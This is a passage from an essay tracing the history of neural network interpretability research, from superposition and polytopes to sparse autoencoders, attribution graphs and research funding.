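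D_i = |W_i|² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

where Ŵ_i is W_i rescaled to length 1. The numerator measures how strongly the network stores the feature, and the denominator measures how many features share its direction. For the pentagon this gives 1/(1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²), or 2/5.

They then trained networks to store up to 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions. As they varied the sparsity, the values of D_i clustered around a few fractions, each corresponding to a geometric arrangement.

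| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Share of a dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem, the problem of finding how mutually repelling points settle on a sphere. The network divides its space into perpendicular subspaces with one small shape in each, so a feature interferes only with the few others in its own shape.

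Real features are rarely equally common or independent, and this distorts the shapes. When one of the pentagon's five features became more frequent, the directions of the other four moved away from it. When it became rare enough, the network stopped representing it and arranged the remaining four in opposite pairs. Features that tended to occur together got perpendicular directions if there was room, and otherwise lay side by side. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions.

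Geometry here describes how a network packs its features, but the features remain the unit of explanation. Each corner of the pentagon stands for one known feature, and without those labels a reader could learn nothing about the input from the shape. Someone who wanted to know what a network had learned would still have to find and name the feature directions.

The experimenters also supplied the features. Their results show that a network can store sparse, independent features in this way, but they do not show that a language model contains such features. Elhage and colleagues thought that the shapes might be "too elegant to be true" and partly specific to their model, and said it was very unclear what would generalise to real networks. Theorists have continued to study the model. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) proves that if the features together use all the available capacity, they must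 fall into separate subspaces and spread evenly within each one. A more recent paper, *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), adds to this theory.

If superposition is common, researchers need to recover more directions than a layer has neurons. From 2023, many used sparse autoencoders to do this.

### The objection from scale

On 23 September 2022, nine days after the superposition paper appeared, Black and colleagues at Conjecture, an AI safety company, posted their proposal to use polytopes instead of directions. They agreed with the superposition paper that features in non-orthogonal directions interfere, but they doubted that directions were the right unit for networks that depend so heavily on nonlinearities.

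If an activation's direction gives its meaning and its length gives only the intensity, then multiplying all of a layer's activations by the same positive number should leave the meaning unchanged. In a linear network without offsets, doubling the activations doubles every class score, so the predicted class stays the same. In a ReLU network with offsets, doubling the activations can switch later neurons on or off.

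For example, let t be the length of the activation vector, and suppose class A scores t and class B scores ReLU(3t − 3). At t = 1, A has the higher score, 1 to 0. At t = 2, B has the higher score, 3 to 2, although the direction is the same.

Black and colleagues observed such changes in InceptionV1. When they scaled up a hidden layer's activations for a photograph of a cougar, the network classified the animal as a cheetah. They acknowledged that the new answer was often related to the old one, which suggests that directions do carry meaning. But each direction seemed to keep its meaning only over some range of lengths, and the theory of features as directions did not specify the range.

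Neighbouring polytopes have similar affine maps, so Black and colleagues proposed treating a group of them as a feature. These polytopes are the linear regions that earlier theorists had counted, not the shapes in the superposition paper, whose corners are feature directions.

To keep track of so many polytopes, "Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" gives each one a spline code, a string of ones and zeros that records which neurons are on or off from a chosen layer to a later one. The Hamming distance between two codes is the number of places where they differ, so it is 2 for 10110 and 10011. The codes of polytopes that share a border usually differ in one place.

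A reader of the forum version questioned whether the objection applied to transformers. Layer normalisation rescales the residual stream to roughly the same length each time a layer reads from it, so doubling the whole vector has almost no effect on what the layer computes. Training should then favour meaningful directions over meaningful polytopes. Sharkey agreed that this seemed reasonable but added that networks can have both. If every border passes through the origin, each polytope extends outwards without limit and is essentially a bundle of directions. He still thought explanations would need to account for the nonlinearities within each layer.

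Normalisation does not fully remove the problem, because it fixes the length of the whole vector but still lets one feature grow relative to the others and switch later neurons on or off. The reader who had asked about normalisation replied that the case for directions does not assume networks are linear throughout. On this view, nonlinear steps turn one set of meaningful directions into another, and a circuit describes that change.

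### Three predictions

Black and colleagues tested their proposal on InceptionV1 and GPT-2 small. They first predicted that a polysemantic direction would pass through several regions that each have a single meaning. To find such regions, they clustered the activations from many inputs. They judged that most clusters had one meaning, such as a kind of animal in InceptionV1 or an emotional state in GPT-2 small.

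Clustering the spline codes also produced groups that each had a single meaning, although a code records only which neurons are on, not how strongly they fire. In GPT-2 small, one cluster contained decimal points in numbers, another contained spans of time, and a third contained references to figures and tables in technical documents. In early layers, "http" and "https" fell into the same cluster. Black and colleagues found these single-meaning clusters only mildly surprising, because the pattern of on and off neurons confines an activation to a small region, which preserves much of the information about its size.

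This is weak evidence for polytopes. As Black and colleagues pointed out, networks compute approximately smooth functions, so inputs with similar activations will usually have similar meanings. Almost any method that groups nearby points should then find meaningful clusters, and theirs did so even without the codes. A reader of the forum version suggested a harder test, which was to check whether polytopes divide the points along one polysemantic direction into stretches with one meaning each. The published clusters don't test this, because they group whole activation vectors or codes.

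A comparison in the same experiment supports the view that directions carry meaning. Black and colleagues applied non-negative matrix factorisation to layer 4 of GPT-2 small. This method approximates each activation vector by adding non-negative amounts of a few shared patterns, each of which is a direction. They asked for 64 directions and checked which clusters of codes lay closest to each. If a strong version of their theory were true, even these directions would cross many polytope borders and change meaning with the vector's length. Instead, the directions appeared largely monosemantic, and the researchers found similar ones in InceptionV1. They concluded that some directions keep their meaning across all the polytopes of a layer, even when most neurons do not.

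Their second prediction was that networks place more borders between inputs of different classes than between inputs of the same class. For pairs of images in InceptionV1, they divided the Hamming distance between the spline codes by the ordinary distance between the activations, because images of different classes are also further apart. Borders were less dense within classes than between them (t = −14.7), and the gap widened in later layers. An untrained network did not have this pattern.

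The t-value shows that the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but Black and colleagues described it as small. The difference also doesn't clearly favour polytopes over features. If some neurons detect properties of dogs and others detect properties of cars, images of dogs and cars will activate different neurons, which may be enough to make the polytope boundaries between the classes slightly denser.

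The remaining prediction concerned the original objection. If borders mark the limits within which a direction keeps its meaning, scaling an activation should change the network's answer mainly where the activation crosses many borders. When the researchers scaled activations down, they found a dense shell of borders about halfway to the origin in every direction they tried, including random ones. They found no such shell in an untrained network. Scaling activations up took them across fewer and fewer borders, but the network's answer still often changed. The researchers considered the prediction only partly confirmed because the borders seemed to mark the inner limit of the valid range but not the outer one.

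In the two-class example, the neuron for class B switches on at t = 1, but B's score overtakes A's only at t = 1.5, where there is no polytope border. Scores can cross inside a single polytope because they change at different rates there.

### Clusters that do not combine

Polytopes also failed to meet Olah's standard. Black and colleagues conceded that although polytopes describe a ReLU network exactly, nobody yet knew how to use them to break it down into features that can be understood independently. They were "not sure" whether the gains were worth the loss of directions that are valid everywhere.

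The difficulty is that clustering assigns each activation to a single cluster, which must then represent everything in the image at once. A duck on a sunny day, a duck in the rain and a dog on a sunny day might need three clusters, and with 30 independent properties the number of clusters could again reach a billion. Directions avoid this because a network can represent a duck on a sunny day by adding a direction for "duck" to one for "sunny".

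A reader asked how polytopes would help someone extract what photographs of sunny days have in common and add it to a photograph of a duck. Sharkey called this one of the major questions to answer before polytopes could be really useful. He suggested looking for directions among the spline codes instead of clustering them, but he expected these directions to interact, so simply adding them would not always work.

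This evidence refines the first explanation of the shift. As with OpenBox, people could name some of the units, but here they had no way to combine them. It is especially useful evidence because it comes from researchers who wanted the geometric approach to succeed.

Competition for researchers' attention may also have played a part. Black and colleagues wrote that most interpretability research, especially on language models, had taken little notice of the theory of linear regions. Leading feature researchers did know of the group's proposal, since Olah, Elhage and Neel Nanda had all given feedback on it. But it was one group's early attempt and left many questions open, including how to handle the attention mechanism in transformers.

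The polytope researchers' criticism of feature directions has lasted better than their alternative. They argued that even a complete list of feature directions would not be enough to predict a network's behaviour, because each combination of active features interferes in its own way, and small differences in interference can decide which later neurons switch on. A researcher often could not tell which neurons would switch on without running the network. Feature researchers still faced a related problem three years later. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) described weights that arise from interference as a central obstacle to explaining how a model works in general, as opposed to why it gave one particular answer.

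In a 2025 interview on the AXRP podcast (episode 41), Sharkey described his later work on a method that divides up a network's parameters instead of its activations.

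## Dictionary learning and attribution graphs, 2023 to 2026

If a layer stores more features than it has neurons, the features lie along directions that nobody knows in advance. Computing a concept activation vector requires someone to first choose a concept and collect examples of it. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) search for these directions without needing labelled examples.

Olah and colleagues had also hoped in 2020 to train networks whose neurons would not mix meanings. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports trying this and giving it up, and explains why with the example of a single neuron that is either on or off. Four features, A to D, are equally common, never occur together, and each predict a different next word. If the neuron fires only on A, the network predicts A's word perfectly but must otherwise guess among the other three, for an average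 loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it fires on both A and B, the network always guesses between two words, for a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even without superposition. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues instead decomposed the network's activations after training.

### A dictionary of directions

An SAE is a small network with two layers. The encoder turns a vector of activations x into a longer list of feature activations, and the decoder uses them to rebuild x:

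f_i = ReLU(w_i · x + b_i)

x′ = c + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + f_F d_F

Each d_i is a direction in the original activation space, and together these directions form the dictionary. Training adjusts all the weights and offsets to minimise

|x − x′|² + λ (f_1 |d_1| + … + f_F |d_F|)

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises feature activations, so that only a few features are active for any input. It includes the length of d_i because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making f_i tiny and d_i very long.

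A dictionary of three directions for two neurons shows why the penalty is necessary. The directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which add up to zero. The activation (2, 0) is twice the first direction, but it is also three times the first plus one of each of the others. Because the directions add up to zero, infinitely many other combinations give the same activation. The penalty is 2λ for the first combination and 5λ for the second, so training favours the one with a single active feature.

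The penalty also makes feature activations too small. With λ = 0.2, the loss is lowest when the first feature is set to 1.9 instead of 2. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues thought this shrinkage significantly harmed their SAEs (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024).

Training finds a direction for each feature but doesn't label it. To label a feature, a researcher reads texts on which it activates, weakly as well as strongly, and proposes a description. Bricken and colleagues also automated this with Claude, Anthropic's language model. Claude wrote a description from some of the texts, then used only that description to predict the feature's activations on new ones. A good description gives predictions that correlate with the real activations.

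### From 512 neurons to 34 million features

Bricken and colleagues began with a transformer that had one feedforward layer of 512 neurons. They trained SAEs on eight billion of its activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and looked most closely at one with 4,096.

One feature responded to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens (words and word fragments) in the training data, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. The neuron that correlated best with the feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages. An SAE trained on a second transformer, which differed only in its random starting weights, learned a feature whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with the Arabic feature's.

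These examples were hand-picked. For a fairer sample, one member of the team scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant he could not guess what the neuron represented. Replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to predicting the next token, and the largest dictionary preserved 94.5%.

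The SAEs also revealed distinctions that nobody had thought to label. The dictionary of 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The dictionary of 4,096 had three. One responded mainly to letters and another to digits. The researchers couldn't explain the third until they decoded the strings and found that it responded to base64 containing ordinary text. These distinctions are a real discovery about the network, but the split also means that the list of features depends on the size of the dictionary, which the researcher chooses.

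*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported similar results from parallel work, including separate features for the apostrophes in words like "we'll" and "won't".

Eight months after the one-layer study, Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in commercial use. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Many features in the larger dictionaries did not fire in a sample of ten million tokens.

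| Features in the dictionary | Share that never fired | Live features (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 3 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

The SAE's loss fell roughly as a power law in training compute. The team could therefore use small runs to estimate how large a dictionary to train, and for how long, on a given compute budget.

The best-known feature fired on descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on photographs of it, although the SAE's training data contained only text. Fixing the feature at ten times its highest observed activation made Claude answer questions as if it were the bridge.

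Such an extreme setting shows that the direction can push the output towards its label, but not what the direction does at ordinary strengths. To find that out, Templeton and colleagues switched features off one at a time on normal text. In one example, John says he wants to be alone, and the model has to continue "John feels". The two features that did most to make it prefer "sad" to "happy" were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness.

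Even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude could list them all. A concept tended to get its own feature only if it was common enough. The team estimated that a concept appearing once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live features. They thought that finding every feature in every layer this way would take more computing power than training Claude had.

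### From Dallas to Austin

An SAE lists the features in one layer but doesn't show how earlier features produce later ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a relative of the SAE called a cross-layer transcoder. An SAE rebuilds the activations it reads, whereas a transcoder reads what goes into the feedforward layers and predicts what comes out. Each feature reads the residual stream x_ℓ at one layer ℓ and can write to that feedforward layer's output and to all later ones:

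a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

y′_ℓ = D_(1→ℓ) a_1 + … + D_(ℓ→ℓ) a_ℓ

JumpReLU leaves numbers above a threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. The matrices E and D are the encoder and decoder weights, and y′_ℓ is the feedforward layer's predicted output.

Replacing the original feedforward layers with these predictions gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer language model, the best version chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it excluded tokens to which the original gave a probability above 80%.

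To study one prompt, the researchers added "error nodes", which supply whatever the transcoder failed to predict, and froze the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values for that prompt. The output then matches the original model's exactly, and each feature's direct effect on a later one is its activation times a fixed weight. For example, a feature with activation 2 and a weight of 0.5 to a later feature contributes 1 to it, and another with activation 3 and a weight of −0.2 contributes −0.6, for a total of 0.4. An attribution graph is the network of these contributions, from the words of the prompt to the answer.

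OpenBox had used the same local linearity, but its affine maps combined the intermediate steps into a single calculation. An attribution graph is valid for only one input, but it shows those steps separately, and people can name many of them.

The graphs still need simplifying because even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Pruning typically removes 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. A researcher then groups related features by hand into "supernodes".

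Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku with 30 million features. When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude correctly answered "Austin". The graph contained a two-step path to this answer, in which features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to favour "Austin". It also contained a shortcut from Dallas to "Austin", consistent with Claude having memorised the link between the two cities.

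Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers tested it on Claude itself:

- Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for saying a capital. Claude now named other state capitals.
- Suppressing the features for saying a capital made Claude continue with something that was not a capital.
- Suppressing Texas and activating the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland changed the answer to "Sacramento".

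Lindsey and colleagues chose the labels and groups before running these tests, which makes the agreement more convincing. But some of the agreement is guaranteed, because the procedure holds activations in earlier layers at values that match the graph's predictions. They therefore gave most weight to changes in the output, and by that standard the California swap is the strongest of the three tests.

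They wrote that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. This is an informal judgement, and the published cases all come from that successful quarter. Even those graphs capture only a small part of what Claude computes. They also don't explain why an attention head attends to one word and not another. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) began to address this four months later in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

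### What more computing power bought

The feature programme now had a method that needed no labelled data and found more features with every increase in computing power. Other people could also inspect the results. Bricken and colleagues published web pages showing when each feature fired and which words it made more likely, so readers could check its label. Anthropic later released code for making attribution graphs of openly available models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Anyone could explore the graphs on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, which also published replications by Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind.

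Training a dictionary with ten times as much compute produces thousands or millions of new features to inspect, but the same increase only makes an estimate of intrinsic dimension more reliable. The amount of compute required was not the main difference between the approaches, since intrinsic dimension and manifold capacity, unlike Betti numbers, could be computed fast enough for large models.

The closest geometric equivalent to dictionary learning was Black and colleagues' clustering of spline codes, which also needed no labels and might have scaled. But nobody knew how to combine the clusters, whereas the features in a dictionary can be added together. This again supports the first explanation of the shift.

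The comparison also supports the third explanation, about people and money. Nobody has spent nearly as much on clustering polytopes as a 34-million-feature dictionary cost. SAEs became popular years after most interpretability researchers had turned to directions, so they strengthened an existing preference rather than creating it.

An SAE also can't show that directions are the right units, because it represents everything as directions. It would represent a ring as a collection of separate directions. Templeton and colleagues themselves considered it quite plausible that some features are higher-dimensional manifolds.

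### Losing to simple baselines

By 2025, researchers were asking whether SAE features were more useful than directions found by methods that need less computation. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. In the first task, each method had to detect whether a text contained a given concept. The score was the probability that the method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The second task, scored from 0 to 2, was to steer the model towards the concept while it still followed an instruction in fluent language.

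| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| SAE feature with a matching label | 0.70 | 0.17 |

These figures are averages over two layers in each model. The difference between average activations takes one subtraction to compute once someone has labelled examples, and it beat the SAE on both tasks. No method that moved activations along a single direction steered nearly as well as prompting.

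The SAE's poor detection score was partly due to its labels. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to pick the feature that best detected each concept, the score rose to about 0.92, but steering did not improve. *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) offered the explanation that the features that respond to a concept in the input are often not the ones that produce it in the output. Choosing features by their effect on the output made steering two to three times as effective. Even a threefold gain on the *AxBench* average would leave SAEs at about 0.5, well short of prompting.

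Templeton and colleagues had earlier found the opposite. They subtracted activations for a few negative examples from those for a few positive ones, and most of the resulting directions failed to steer Claude where SAE features had succeeded. They warned that this might hold only when examples are scarce. If so, the two results are compatible, and a dictionary is most useful to someone who has few examples.

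A team at Google DeepMind reached a similarly discouraging result in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). They wanted to detect harmful requests, including kinds that had not appeared in training. A linear probe on the raw activations detected even the new kinds almost perfectly, but probes restricted to a few SAE features did noticeably worse on them. Training SAEs on conversations closed only about half the gap. The team made SAE research a lower priority but kept SAEs as one tool among several.

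This was a harder test than reading labels, because the main reason to find the "right" features had been that they should carry over to unfamiliar inputs. But both comparisons started from concepts the researchers already had in mind. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) based their reply on this, in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. The feature for base64 that encodes ordinary text illustrates their point, because nobody could have trained a probe for it without first suspecting that it existed.

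The negative results do little to support the older geometric programme, because the methods that beat the SAEs, the linear probe and the difference between averages, are simpler ways of finding directions in activation space. The results also weaken the case for attribution graphs less than it may seem, since Ameisen and colleagues point out that one can build useful graphs from ordinary neurons.

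### Automation, replication and weights

Reading the graphs was still slow, so researchers used language models to help. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave a model the descriptions of the features in a graph and asked it to group them. The model found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts like the one about Dallas. They also annotated 1,000 graphs from Wikipedia text and had a model pick out the ones worth examining by hand.

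In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) grouped features by what activates them and what they affect, instead of by their descriptions alone. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, this led them to groups of features responsible for a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safety training) that produced harmful advice. They could steer the model with these groups. Arora and Wu had led the *AxBench* comparison, so at least these critics of SAEs kept working with features and circuits.

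Other groups have begun to check the most striking findings. Lindsey and colleagues had reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes. At the line break before the second line of a couplet, features for possible last words such as "rabbit" were already active, and changing them changed the ending. They found such features in about half of the poems they examined. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tests this result on openly available models. After a reviewer asked whether one of its experiments had been large enough to detect an effect, rerunning it revealed a mechanism the first version had missed.

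Researchers still dispute whether an SAE would find the same features twice. The correlation of 0.91 for Arabic script was encouraging, but *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that SAEs can behave well even if their features aren't reproducible.

Some researchers have responded to these problems by decomposing the weights instead of the activations. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, including Sharkey, proposed one way to do this in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). They looked for components that add up to the network's original weights, with as few as possible needed for any one input and each as simple as possible. For example, a layer that doubles its first input and triples its second has the weight matrix

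[2 0; 0 3] = [2 0; 0 0] + [0 0; 0 3]

where a semicolon starts a new row. For the input (1, 0), the second component can be deleted without changing the output, so only the first explains it. Goodfire's *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (May 2026) decomposes the weights of a language model.

A component of the weights can act on several dimensions at once, so this approach doesn't require the assumption that every unit is a single direction. The goal is still to find separate parts that a person can examine one at a time, which is what Olah asked for in 2022.

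## Jobs, funding, training and venues, 2017 to 2026

Anthropic spent money on large dictionaries years after most interpretability researchers had started studying directions. If money caused that shift away from geometry, jobs and grants for feature research should have been available before the main results of 2017 to 2020, and geometric research should have been short of both.

### A journal run by volunteers

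Feature researchers had a journal that some of them had started. Shan Carter and Chris Olah, then both at Google, launched *Distill* on 20 March 2017 with the support of OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research. Carter and Olah (2017) explained in *Distill* that existing conferences and journals could not publish interactive diagrams, so work that relied on such diagrams often did not count as an academic contribution.

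Distill's purpose did not favour features over geometry. The editors singled out for praise an early article about optimisation, Gabriel Goh's *Why Momentum Really Works*. Olah's post on topology, with its pictures of layers bending the plane, would also have suited the journal well. But he stopped writing deep learning articles for the blog where that post had appeared, and most of what he published in Distill was about neurons and directions.

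The journal reached many readers with little money. In its first seventeen months it published 12 papers and had over a million readers, according to Distill (2018). Some articles had notebooks that let readers rerun the experiments in a browser, and about 6,000 people opened one, roughly 3% of those who viewed these articles. The editors were unpaid and could spend 20 to 80 hours helping authors with a single article.

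The Circuits collaboration was easy to join. Its members worked in an open Slack channel where newcomers could ask for a small project. Distill invited short articles on single circuits or families of neurons, so a newcomer could publish something useful about just ten neurons. Proving a bound on linear regions takes more mathematical training, and a partial proof is rarely publishable. This difference probably helped the circuits approach spread, but the collaboration had only nine listed participants.

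Distill's editors suspended the journal on 2 July 2021 because they were burnt out. They no longer believed that publishing in a journal made institutions take unusual formats more seriously, and they recommended that most authors publish their articles themselves (Distill, 2021). Anthropic's researchers did this with the Transformer Circuits Thread. Feature research grew fastest after the suspension, so Distill cannot have caused that growth directly, although its articles had already shown many readers what a neuron might detect.

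### Company salaries and safety grants

Companies paid for most of the early feature work. Olah and Satyanarayan traced their research at Google to 2015, when attempts to visualise what networks had learned led to DeepDream, a program that fills photographs with dreamlike patterns. Olah spent four years at Google Brain, led OpenAI's interpretability team until December 2020 and then helped found Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*.

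These salaries came before the results of 2017 to 2020, as the third explanation requires. But they did not clearly favour one approach, since Google had also paid for the follow-ups to Olah's topology post. Earlier, in 2012, Olah had received a $100,000 Thiel Fellowship, which supports young people who do research or start companies instead of going to university.

Charities concerned with the risks of advanced AI later became important funders of interpretability, but in 2017 they had little money to offer. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimated that organisations explicitly working on AI safety spent $1.75 million in 2014 and $6.56 million in 2016. The largest technical group, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had seven research fellows and had put little emphasis on deep learning. OpenAI and Google Brain probably had the equivalent of 0.5 to 1.5 full-time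 safety researchers. These estimates exclude people who studied neural networks for other reasons, so they do not measure Google's feature research, but they suggest that safety money drew few people into it before 2017.

The first grant connected with Distill was also small. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy, which had a programme on the risks of advanced AI, gave $25,000 towards a $125,000 prize for clear explanations of machine learning (date from Open Philanthropy's *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning*). The other donors were Olah, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jeff Dean of Google, and DeepMind. Open Philanthropy thought clearer explanations might eventually make networks easier to interpret, but said this was "not a major consideration" in its decision.

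Larger grants for interpretability followed the Circuits articles. In 2021, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for research on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that reliably try to do what their designers intend. Its *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* let applicants ask for up to $1 million over two years. Olah wrote the section on interpretability, which cited the Circuits articles as evidence that people could reverse-engineer parts of a network. He expected most successful proposals to resemble that work, though he was "also open to other ideas".

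Olah thus both produced the results that justified the programme and described what it should fund. This gave feature research an advantage, but he also explained why a safety funder might prefer it. An auditor who found that a "female" neuron excites a "nurse" neuron and inhibits a "doctor" neuron would probably recognise a bias. If the neurons instead stood for "wheel/female/tree" and "car/nurse/waterfall", the auditor could not interpret the connection. A Betti number would be even less useful, because it does not identify concepts such as "nurse". Part of the funding advantage therefore came from having units that people could name, which is the first explanation of the shift.

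Interest in the field had also grown before the grants did. *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, a response to Olah's section, says its writer was much more interested in mechanistic interpretability, and more optimistic about it, than four years earlier. That is one person's view, but it fits the order of events. Another reader had begun to reproduce the Circuits results and, because finding the notebooks had taken longer than expected, left a tip for others about where to find them.

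The awards, made in April 2022, totalled $16,604,737 across several areas of alignment research. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists 24 recipients, six of them under interpretability, but does not give amounts for individual areas. One of the six was David Bau, who had led the work on Network Dissection five years earlier. Another was Surya Ganguli of Stanford, who has used geometry and statistical physics to study neural networks, so a geometric background did not rule out an applicant.

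### Twenty-seven million dollars for theory

Mathematicians who studied deep learning had substantial funding of their own. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Simons Foundation jointly funded two teams, one led by the University of California, Berkeley, and the other by Johns Hopkins University. Each team received $10 million over five years, according to NSF. The US Office of Naval Research gave $7.5 million over five years to a seven-university team led by Richard Baraniuk, who had described networks as splines in his work with Balestriero.

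The organisers of the joint programme must have planned its theory grants before *Zoom In* appeared, because letters of intent were due on 27 March 2020, only seventeen days later. The grants were therefore not a response to the success of feature research. BigDATAwire's *UC Berkeley to Lead $10M NSF/Simons Foundation Project Studying Theoretical Basis* (2020) reported the Berkeley award that August, and Baraniuk's university announced his grant six days later.

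| Date | Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | Distill Prize | Clear explanations of machine learning | $25,000 |
| 2020 | Teams led by Berkeley and Johns Hopkins | Theory of deep learning | $20,000,000 |
| 2020 | Baraniuk's team | Theory of deep learning | $7,500,000 |
| April 2022 | 24 named researchers | AI alignment, including interpretability | $16,604,737 |
| November 2022 | Bau's group | Interpreting language models | $562,128 |
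| September 2023 | A postdoctoral researcher in Bau's group | Mechanistic interpretability | $116,072 |
| 2024 | Bau's group | Interpreting language models | $1,095,017 |

Open Philanthropy also gave $1 million to a Harvard group led by Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, who co-authored the work on concept vectors, $737,000 to a group led by Atticus Geiger, whose work on causal abstraction appears above, and $70,000 to Neel Nanda for independent research. With these added to the table, the grants to Bau, Harvard, Geiger and Nanda after April 2022 come to about $3.6 million. Even if all the April 2022 money had gone to interpretability, the total for interpretability would be $20.2 million, less than the $27.5 million for theory.

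These are not all the grants that either side received, and they omit company spending. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* assumed that a researcher at a company cost about $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing. At that rate, the nine researchers listed in the Circuits collaboration would have cost roughly $2.7 million in 2020 if all had worked full-time. The three theory awards came to $5.5 million a year. The estimate is probably too high for some of the nine, who may not have worked full-time, and too low for others, but it gives no reason to think that circuits researchers had more money than theorists when *Zoom In* appeared.

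However, most theorists did not use their grants to interpret trained networks. The Berkeley and Johns Hopkins teams met in autumn 2021 to discuss why deep learning succeeds, where it fails and how to design better methods, according to the Simons Foundation's *Simons Collaboration on Mathematical and Scientific Foundations of Deep Learning Annual Meeting*. These questions are about networks in general, so an answer could explain why wide networks train well without identifying what any neuron in GPT-2 does.

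Baraniuk's plans came closer to interpretability. In Rice University's *Researchers set sights on theory of deep learning* (2020), he said that individual neurons were easy to describe but that nobody understood how millions of them fit together. Olah and colleagues had identified the same gap that spring and responded by studying a few neurons at a time. Baraniuk's team instead wanted general principles from mathematics, statistics and formal verification, which tries to prove that a system behaves as intended.

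The third explanation is more plausible in a narrower form, that the funders who supported geometry wanted theorems and few people had a job that rewarded them for using geometry to explain one trained network. That would also help explain why nobody spent thousands of hours studying the shapes inside InceptionV1. The explanation fails for 2020 if it means that geometers had no money.

### "Geometric deep learning"

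Michael Bronstein and colleagues popularised the term "geometric deep learning" for designing networks that respect the symmetries of their data. This is a different activity from the geometric programme, but the similar name makes it easy to overestimate how many people were working on the programme.

Suppose a network has to predict a property of a molecule from the numbers 1, 2 and 4, one for each of its three atoms. The order in which a chemist lists the atoms has no physical meaning. An ordinary neuron with weights 3, 1 and 0 gives 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5 for this order, but 3 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 14 for the reverse. A neuron with a weight of 1 for every atom gives 7 for any order. With this constraint built in, the network does not have to learn from examples that order is irrelevant. Similar constraints cover rotations of an object and the renumbering of points in a graph.

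Here the engineer builds the geometry into the network before training begins, whereas manifold capacity and Betti numbers measure what training has produced. A network can handle every rotation of a molecule consistently and still be as hard to interpret as any other. The circuits group started from a trained network, InceptionV1, and found rotated copies of curve detectors that its designers had not required.

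The number of papers and jobs in geometric deep learning is therefore a poor measure of how many people tried to use geometry to interpret trained networks. It suggests, though, that some of the talent went into building models instead. Someone who knew group theory could use it to build a better model of molecules and measure the improvement, but there was no agreed way to measure success in using it to interpret a classifier. People with a background in geometry could also work in neuroscience, where researchers continued to use manifolds to compare brain recordings.

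Geometers also had places to publish. *Nature Communications* published Cohen and colleagues' study of object manifolds. A workshop on symmetry and geometry in neural representations, held at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, has its own proceedings, and the volume for its third and fourth editions (2024 and 2025) has at least 791 pages. If the workshop has met every year, it began in 2022, two years before the conference ICML held a workshop on mechanistic interpretability. Some of the NeurIPS workshop's authors now study trained language models. *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields* (Yocum, Allen and colleagues, 2026) extends linear probes to features that are functions on a curved space.

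### Two communities with similar methods

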